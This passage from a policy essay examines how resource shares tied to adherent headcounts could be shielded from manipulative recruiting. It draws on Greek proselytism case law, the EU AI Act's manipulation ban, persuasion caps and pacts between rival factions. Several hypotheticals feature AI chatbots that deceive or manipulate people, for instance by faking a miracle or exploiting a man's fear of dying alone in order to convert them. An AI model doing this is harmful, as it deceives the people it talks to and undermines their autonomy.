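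With continual recomputing, the opponents would reach 95 percent about 22 years later. That is a short delay when the resources are galaxies that nobody can reach for millions of years, so it would do little harm to honest converts, but it would also do little to deter patient manipulators. A long-lasting discount on a single count would deter them more, but it would also do more harm to people who converted because they learned something.

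The discount would also slow moral disasters. If propaganda quickly led half the population to support persecuting a minority, most of their shares would stay with their earlier views for several years, giving critics time to respond. This benefit is greatest when bad ideas spread faster than good ones and collapse sooner.

### More selective discounts

Officials could avoid penalizing every recent convert by looking at how each conversion happened. They might give Maya full weight if she changed her mind after an open debate, and none if a recruiter had deceived her. But it is unclear who should judge whether persuasion was legitimate, and examining each conversion would take a great deal of work. New York already let party members challenge a voter's sincerity, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought this was too cumbersome to stop large-scale raiding, because each case required an "inquiry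 into the voter's mind" and removed only one name.

In Tennessee, by contrast, the same court had preferred individual checks to a blanket rule. A home, a driver's licence and a car registration are fairly good evidence of where someone lives, but nothing comparable shows why someone believes in a god. Recruiters would also coach their converts to describe a long and thoughtful search.

A discount could instead apply only when an unusually large number of people change views at once. Officials wouldn't have to examine anyone's motives, and AI campaigns in the last weeks before a count would be easy to spot. But a sudden shift can have a good cause, such as a decisive argument or proof that a prophet forged his miracles. The surge in Labour's membership would have triggered the discount, although it followed a referendum that gave people an obvious reason to get interested in politics.

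Factions could also exploit the threshold. If the discount applied only to views that gained more than 1 percent of humanity in a year, a faction could add just under 80 million people a year, or almost a tenth of the population over ten years, without triggering the discount. A rival could pay people to join that faction, pushing it over the threshold and reducing the weight of its sincere converts.

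Converts could instead get full weight once they pass a test of understanding. Maya might have to explain the main arguments for A and B and the best objection to each. The test would reward people for considering alternatives, but Daniel could pass it easily after an AI system had used his fear of dying alone to draw him into a church. Factions with good tutors would get more people through the test, and whoever wrote the questions could make one religion's arguments harder to explain than another's.

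Testing only converts would also be unfair to them. The U.S. Supreme Court raised this objection in *Dunn v. Blumstein*, where it refused to let Tennessee require newcomers to have knowledge it had never required of longtime residents. If everyone had to take the test, many lifelong adherents would fail, and the count would exclude people for being uneducated. In 1970, the U.S. Congress banned tests of literacy, education and knowledge for voters.

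It might be fairer to have everyone, including lifelong adherents, state their view twice, a year apart. Ruth and Maya would then face the same requirement. Anyone who gave the same answer both times would count in full, and anyone who didn't could confirm their view later. Most of the effect of a single AI conversation would probably fade within the year, so the rule would exclude many short-lived conversions without penalizing lasting ones for decades.

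Recruiters could respond by talking to the same people again just before the second confirmation. At the earlier estimate of £2.80 for a listener's time, this would add very little to the cost of winning a galaxy. Choosing each person's second confirmation date at random would force recruiters to stay in contact all year, but an AI companion that someone talks to every day would do so anyway.

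## Protecting how beliefs are formed

Another kind of safeguard gives converts full weight from the first day but limits how recruiters may win them. If Maya left B for A, her share would go with her at once, provided nobody had forced, bribed or tricked her. Courts and regulators already enforce such limits for other reasons, and rival campaigns could also agree on them among themselves.

### A visit to the cantor's wife

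Greece made proselytism a crime in 1938, under the Metaxas dictatorship. The law, amended a year later, banned any "direct or indirect attempt to intrude on the religious beliefs" of someone of another faith to undermine those beliefs. It listed improper means such as inducements, material assistance, fraud, and taking advantage of a person's inexperience, need or naivety.

In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness from Crete whom police had arrested more than sixty times. In March 1986 he and his wife visited Georgia Kyriakaki, whose husband was the cantor at a local Orthodox church. They said they brought good news and read to her from a religious book. Her husband called the police. The Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis of exploiting her inexperience, partly because he had analysed the Bible too skilfully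 for her to challenge. She testified that the visit lasted 15 minutes at most and hadn't influenced her beliefs.

The European court ruled by six votes to three that the conviction violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion. The court said this freedom includes a right to try to convince one's neighbour, because otherwise the right to change religion would probably remain "a dead letter". But it used a 1956 report drawn up under the World Council of Churches to distinguish bearing witness from improper proselytism. Improper methods include offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting pressure on people in distress, violence and brainwashing. The Greek courts had only repeated the wording of the law, without showing that Kokkinakis had done any of these things. The European court declined to define improper proselytism in general, and it left the Greek law in force.

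### Officers and airmen

Five years later, in *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the same court considered three Pentecostal air force officers whom Greece had convicted of proselytizing both airmen and civilians. It judged the two groups separately:

| Person approached | What happened | Could Greece punish the officers? |
|---|---|---|
| Antoniadis, an airman | Felt obliged to join religious discussions because the officers outranked him | Yes |
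| Kokkalis, an airman | Had about 80 discussions with two officers, who at first hid that they weren't Orthodox | Yes |
| Kafkas, an airman | Converted, and testified that he had started the conversations and felt no pressure | Yes |
| The Baïramis family | Heard one sermon after an officer calmed a relative who was raging at his wife | No |
| Anastassia Zounara | Heard that the devil possessed her and her children, while her marriage was breaking down | No |

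The court found no evidence that the officers had threatened the airmen or offered them anything. But unlike the civilians, who were free to leave, the airmen were subordinates, and a subordinate can't easily refuse a conversation with a superior or walk away from it. This mattered because it could amount to improper pressure even if the officers didn't apply it consciously.

Without judging anyone's theology, officials counting adherents could ask whether people being recruited were able to end the conversation safely. They would look most closely at recruiting by employers, landlords, teachers and prison guards.

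The test is less convincing in Zounara's case. The court found no improper pressure, partly because she eventually cut all ties with the Pentecostals. But if pressure had fully worked, she would have stayed, and nobody would have had this evidence. An AI system that exploits Daniel's fear of dying alone would also pass the test, since he can close the app whenever he likes.

Kafkas's case raises the opposite problem. His father told the court that the officers had used their rank to convert him, and the judges concluded that he "must have felt to a certain extent constrained", although Kafkas denied it. Under headcount weighting, officials wouldn't have to guess whether a convert felt constrained, because they could disregard a registration made under a superior's influence until the person had left that relationship and confirmed it. Kafkas first visited the Pentecostal church after his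 discharge, so his registration would probably have counted.

Both judgments set limits on what Greece could punish, but neither addressed what should happen to the membership of people whom recruiters had pressured. That question would be central if resources were divided by headcount, because a group could pay a fine for its recruiter's conduct and still keep the galaxy it gained by counting the convert.

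### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

*Chapter II* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. *Recital 29*, in the act's preamble, explains that the ban concerns systems that materially distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, particularly to their health or finances. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that a system is banned only if it meets all the conditions.

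Suppose a chatbot fakes a miracle to convince Maya that A is true, and she registers with A. The technique is deceptive and changed her behaviour, but it is unclear whether it harmed her in the relevant sense. People who change religion today don't usually lose money or fall ill. Under headcount weighting, whether she was harmed might depend on who owns her share. If it belongs to A from then on, she has lost a galaxy, which looks like a serious financial loss, but she has lost much less if she can still redirect it. The same fake miracle might be illegal under one ownership rule and legal under the other, although no court has considered such a case.

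The ban also doesn't cover what the Commission's guidelines call "lawful persuasion". Such persuasion is transparent and respects individual autonomy, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

 

An AI recruiter that reveals its purpose and sticks to the facts would probably qualify. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. This ban could cover an app that makes leaving a religion's register needlessly confusing, but it wouldn't affect an honest sermon.

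There has been little enforcement so far. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it only took effect on 2 August 2026. Member states had to name their national contact points by August 2025, yet the Commission's list covered only eight of the 27 by March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). When the Commission asked governments whether the list of banned practices needed changing, most saw no need, and they said they lacked concrete cases from which to judge how well the bans worked (European Commission, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026).

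The EU also divides responsibility, with its AI Office supervising general-purpose models and national authorities handling other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A church's chatbot built on another company's model might therefore involve both. The AI Office can fine a model's provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine that large matters to a company, but a faction expecting thousands of galaxies might treat it as an ordinary expense.

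Since August 2026, certain AI systems have also had to tell users they are dealing with AI, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports. Experiments suggest that such labels hardly weaken persuasion. People may care more about whom a recruiter works for. Kyriakaki testified that she wouldn't have let her visitors in if they had told her they were Jehovah's Witnesses.

### Honest persuasion in enormous quantities

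Suppose A's chatbot identifies itself as an AI working for A, makes only accurate claims and lets anyone leave. It talks to a billion people and never mentions an argument against A. The Greek cases and the AI Act's ban on manipulation both seem to allow this, even if B can afford only a third as many conversations.

Officials could limit the amount of recruiting instead of its content, so they wouldn't have to decide whether anybody's arguments were fair. In the contest model, if A spends £3 million and B spends £1 million, A wins three quarters of the persuadable people. With a cap of £1 million each, A and B would each win half. A cap of £100,000 each would produce the same split and save another £1.8 million.

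But a cap on each faction would encourage A to found ten nominally separate groups with £100,000 each. A cap on the number of approaches each person receives would be harder to evade, but someone would have to record who talked to whom about religion. Such records would be dangerous in the hands of a government that persecutes a minority.

A milder rule would require every registration page to include a short reply written by adherents of each rival view. Before Maya joined A, she could read the best case for staying with B. Many people would skip it, as they skip terms and conditions. Still, the rule would impose little burden, and it would help most when a one-sided campaign had left out something important.

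AI developers could give their models similar rules, such as mentioning the main objections whenever they argue for a religion. This would reach more conversations than a rule for registration pages. However, a developer that chose which objections to include would influence the shares of every view its users discussed.

### Cancelling opposed campaigns

Rival factions might voluntarily limit recruiting through the kind of deal that Ord proposed for opposing charities. In his example, two donors plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign, but instead agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support.

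The deal can work even if each donor thinks their own side campaigns better. Suppose each believes their charity is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two opposing $1,000 donations as worth a net $500 to their own side. They should still prefer that the combined $2,000 go to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

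Ord adds that the donors could have planned to give different amounts. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could cancel $1,000 each, and he would still give $9,000 to gun control. This is fair if only the difference between the two sums matters. If the ratio matters, it would be a bad deal for Rebecca, because Christopher's side would go from about 91 percent of the spending to all of it.

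Conversion pacts would face the same problem. If A plans to spend £3 million and B £1 million, cancelling £1 million each leaves B with no recruiters. The contest model implies they should instead cut their budgets by the same percentage. If both cut 90 percent, A still outspends B by three to one, and they free £3.6 million for something they both value. The right method depends on how persuasion works, so the factions might disagree about it even if both wanted a deal.

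Factions that agree to cut their persuasion budgets would also have to worry about everyone who didn't sign. Suppose A, B and C each have £1 million and would each win a third of the persuadable people. If A and B cut their budgets to £100,000, C wins 83 percent. A pact between A and B is safer if it only stops them from recruiting each other's adherents and leaves them free to compete with C for everyone else.

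### Why such deals are rare

In 2012 a website called Repledge tried to put a version of Ord's idea into practice. Americans would pledge money to the Republicans or the Democrats and name a charity. The site would send matched pledges to the charities and pass any surplus to the party that had raised more. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, but the commissioners split three to three. According to Ord, the site closed before it made any trades, presumably because of these legal doubts.

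Tomasik hadn't heard of any organization that cancels opposing donations, and suggests several reasons why. Each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, and the weaker side may not want to admit its weakness by accepting a worse exchange rate. Opposing organizations often do other useful work, such as the health services that Planned Parenthood provides alongside its lobbying. Some donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy.

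All of these reasons apply to missions, which may run schools and clinics as well as preach. Missions also face another obstacle, because someone who believes that God commands preaching can't easily sell a promise to stop, even to benefit a good cause. The Pentecostal officers in Greece, for example, belonged to a church that considers evangelism every believer's duty.

Rules about methods may be easier for such churches to accept. The report that the European court used in *Kokkinakis* described evangelism as an essential mission of every Christian, but condemned bribery and pressure as corruptions of it. A church could sign a pact on those terms without giving up its duty to preach. But unless someone checks what missionaries do, a church could easily condemn these methods while its own missionaries still use them.

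### Checking who keeps a pact

Ord divides the problem of trust into two parts. Factual trust concerns whether the other side is doing what it promised. Rebecca can ask to see Christopher's receipt from Oxfam, and both can put down deposits that they lose if they cheat. Counterfactual trust concerns what the other side would have done without the deal. Christopher may never have intended to donate to gun control, and no receipt can prove that he had intended to. Ord thinks this problem is smaller in short agreements between people who know each other's character.

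In a race for converts, it would be especially hard to establish counterfactual trust, meaning trust in what the other side says it would have done without a deal. A could announce an enormous mission it never planned to launch and demand concessions from B for cancelling it. Using last year's audited spending as the baseline would prevent this, but only until factions learned to spend heavily in the year before negotiations.

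AI recruiting could make it easier for factions to trust each other's accounts of how they recruit. In a separate opinion in *Kokkinakis*, Judge Martens complained that the Greek courts had only an extremely vague idea of what Kokkinakis had said to Kyriakaki. A chatbot can keep a complete transcript, and auditors from a rival faction could pose as ordinary users to see how it behaves. Auditors couldn't check a missionary at a family dinner as easily, so a pact might push dishonest recruiting into private homes.

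Repeated dealings also help. Ord and Tomasik both point out that people have more reason to cooperate when they expect to deal with each other again, because they can punish a cheat by ending the arrangement. If officials recompute the shares every year, B can respond to A's cheating by recruiting more the next year. If they fix the shares on a single date, A can cheat the week before and B will have no later round in which to respond.

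If adherents are counted only once, a deposit made beforehand would therefore have to deter cheating. Suppose A and B have 30 loyal adherents each, and 40 undecided people would split evenly if neither side recruited. A faction that cheated could win up to 20 extra galaxies. If auditors catch half of all cheats, each faction must deposit at least 40 galaxies to make cheating unprofitable, which is more than its loyal adherents' shares. If auditors catch 90 percent, about 22 are enough. The deposit couldn't be money, because no faction has enough today. But if the shares belong to individual people, A's leaders can't pledge galaxies without asking each owner.

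A pact against recruiting each other's adherents can also harm people who never signed it, even when it works. If faction A promises not to approach faction B's adherents, Maya, who belongs to B, may never hear the argument that would have convinced her. Factions could avoid some of this harm by banning unsolicited approaches but still answering anyone who asks.

### The power to define manipulation

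Greece shows how a ban on improper methods of conversion can extend beyond bribery. Its courts convicted people for promising refugees cheap housing or offering a scholarship, both of which resemble bribes. But they also convicted people for comparing the Church to "a theatre, a market, a cinema" and for giving booklets to "illiterate peasants". They acquitted others who had merely discussed their beliefs or distributed booklets door to door.

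Greek police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, and courts convicted 208, according to figures from Kokkinakis that the government didn't dispute. About 95 percent of the arrests led to no conviction, but they could still frighten people out of preaching. The group had an estimated 25,000 to 70,000 members, so there was one arrest for every 6 to 16 members, although some people were arrested repeatedly.

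If shares of future resources depended on these decisions, every faction would want its own people as judges. Judge Pettiti, who agreed that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's rights, warned against letting a state assess people's weakness in order to punish whoever had tried to convert them. Judge Martens argued that a state that must be neutral between religions has no standard for deciding which preaching is proper. He would have left religious coercion to civil courts unless it was also an ordinary crime, such as assault.

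Abandoning all limits would avoid this problem but reward whoever was best at threats and fraud. It would be better to limit what judges can award. If they find that A pressured Maya, they could let her register again in private, with nobody from A or B present, but they couldn't give her share to B. B would then gain nothing by accusing A falsely unless Maya wanted to return. A could still lose her if she had only pretended to believe. This wouldn't undo manipulation that had changed what she sincerely believes, but it would leave judges much less power to abuse.

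Officials could also ban only the methods that representatives of all the rival views condemn. The representatives would probably all condemn violence, threats and forged signatures, since each would fear the others using them. They might never agree on whether frightening children with hell is manipulation, in which case it would remain legal.

### Whether limits protect the majority

A rule that treats every view alike can still favour the largest. Suppose 90 of every 100 people hold A and 10 hold B. Each side approaches 1,000 people at random and converts 1 percent of those who hold the other view. B reaches 900 followers of A and converts nine, while A reaches 100 followers of B and converts one. A ban on approaching strangers would therefore prevent nine conversions to B for every one to A.

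Judge Valticos, who defended the Greek law and dissented in *Kokkinakis*, made a related point without intending it as a criticism. He said there were no cases about attempts to convert people from other religions because nearly all Greeks were Orthodox, so small sects naturally looked for followers among them. Montgomery (2011), in *Greek opposition to evangelism*, wrote that the law had caused serious problems for non-Orthodox groups. He was not a neutral observer, since he had represented the Pentecostal officers, but the arrests support his account.

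The best reply is to restrict pressure and leave ordinary recruiting alone. Followers of large views usually control more schools, workplaces and government offices, so a ban on using authority to win converts should restrain them most if officials apply it evenly. The rule in *Larissis* would protect a Pentecostal airman from an Orthodox colonel as much as an Orthodox airman from a Pentecostal one. The officers complained of discrimination, but the court found no evidence that Greece had applied the law to them in a discriminatory way. Still, officials who share the colonel's religion may not notice pressure that seems normal to them. They could publish complaints and outcomes for each view so that any pattern is at least visible.

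### Protection that closes minds

Greece's ban began as an attempt to protect children. The Orthodox Church complained that a Bible society was spreading propaganda among Orthodox schoolchildren, and it got a clause against proselytism into the constitution of 1844. More than a century later, the country still had compulsory religious instruction and treated proselytism in a school as an especially serious offence, so a child could hear one religion's case every week while the law kept its rivals away.

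Under headcount weighting, this arrangement would greatly benefit the established religion. It could raise millions of adherents like Ruth, each adding a galaxy to its share, and call any attempt to reach them manipulation. Removing all protection would be no better, since rival factions would then target children too.

A reasonable compromise would be to let parents teach their religion but count nobody as an adherent until adulthood. A trustee would hold each child's share, and at 18 Ruth could read the case for other views and register in private. Schools could describe several religions without recommending one, though adherents of some religions would object even to that. Her parents would still have an enormous head start, but a faction could no longer gain a share from a child who had never had a chance to refuse.

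Adults need a right to hear other views as well as protection from pressure. A community that blocks its members' access to outside websites may say it is protecting them from AI manipulation. Officials could let people block outside messages for themselves but forbid leaders to do it for them. This rule would be hard to enforce, because a woman who fears losing her family may say she prefers not to look.

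### Views that can't survive without converts

Small groups often lose members to the surrounding culture. If a sect of 10,000 people loses 5 percent a year and gains nobody, it has about 6,000 left after ten years and 2,100 after thirty. A limit on recruiting that barely affects a large church could therefore eliminate the sect and its share of future resources.

Even a rule requiring recruiters to identify themselves can hurt an unpopular view. Kyriakaki would have shut the door on Jehovah's Witnesses before they had said anything about their beliefs. Two dissenting judges in her case thought honest teaching must be open and must not use false pretexts to enter someone's home. But concealment may be the only way for a sect to get a hearing from people who have learned to despise it.

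Helping such groups reach people openly would be fairer than letting them hide. Officials could give every registered view, however small, a page in the same public guide and a reply on every rival's registration page. Kyriakaki could then read the Witnesses' case without having strangers in her house. To stop large factions from splitting into hundreds of tiny ones to get more space, officials could require each group to have a minimum number of adherents who belong to no other registered group, though this would exclude the smallest views.

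Rules against inducements need similar care. The Greek definition of proselytism included "moral support or material assistance", and Kokkinakis objected that it could punish acts that any religion would require. A persecuted group may depend on feeding and housing its members when nobody else will. Officials could allow help given whether or not people join, and ban help that depends on registration. A person who joined out of gratitude for a meal would then count in full toward the group's share, but a person who had to register before being fed would not count.
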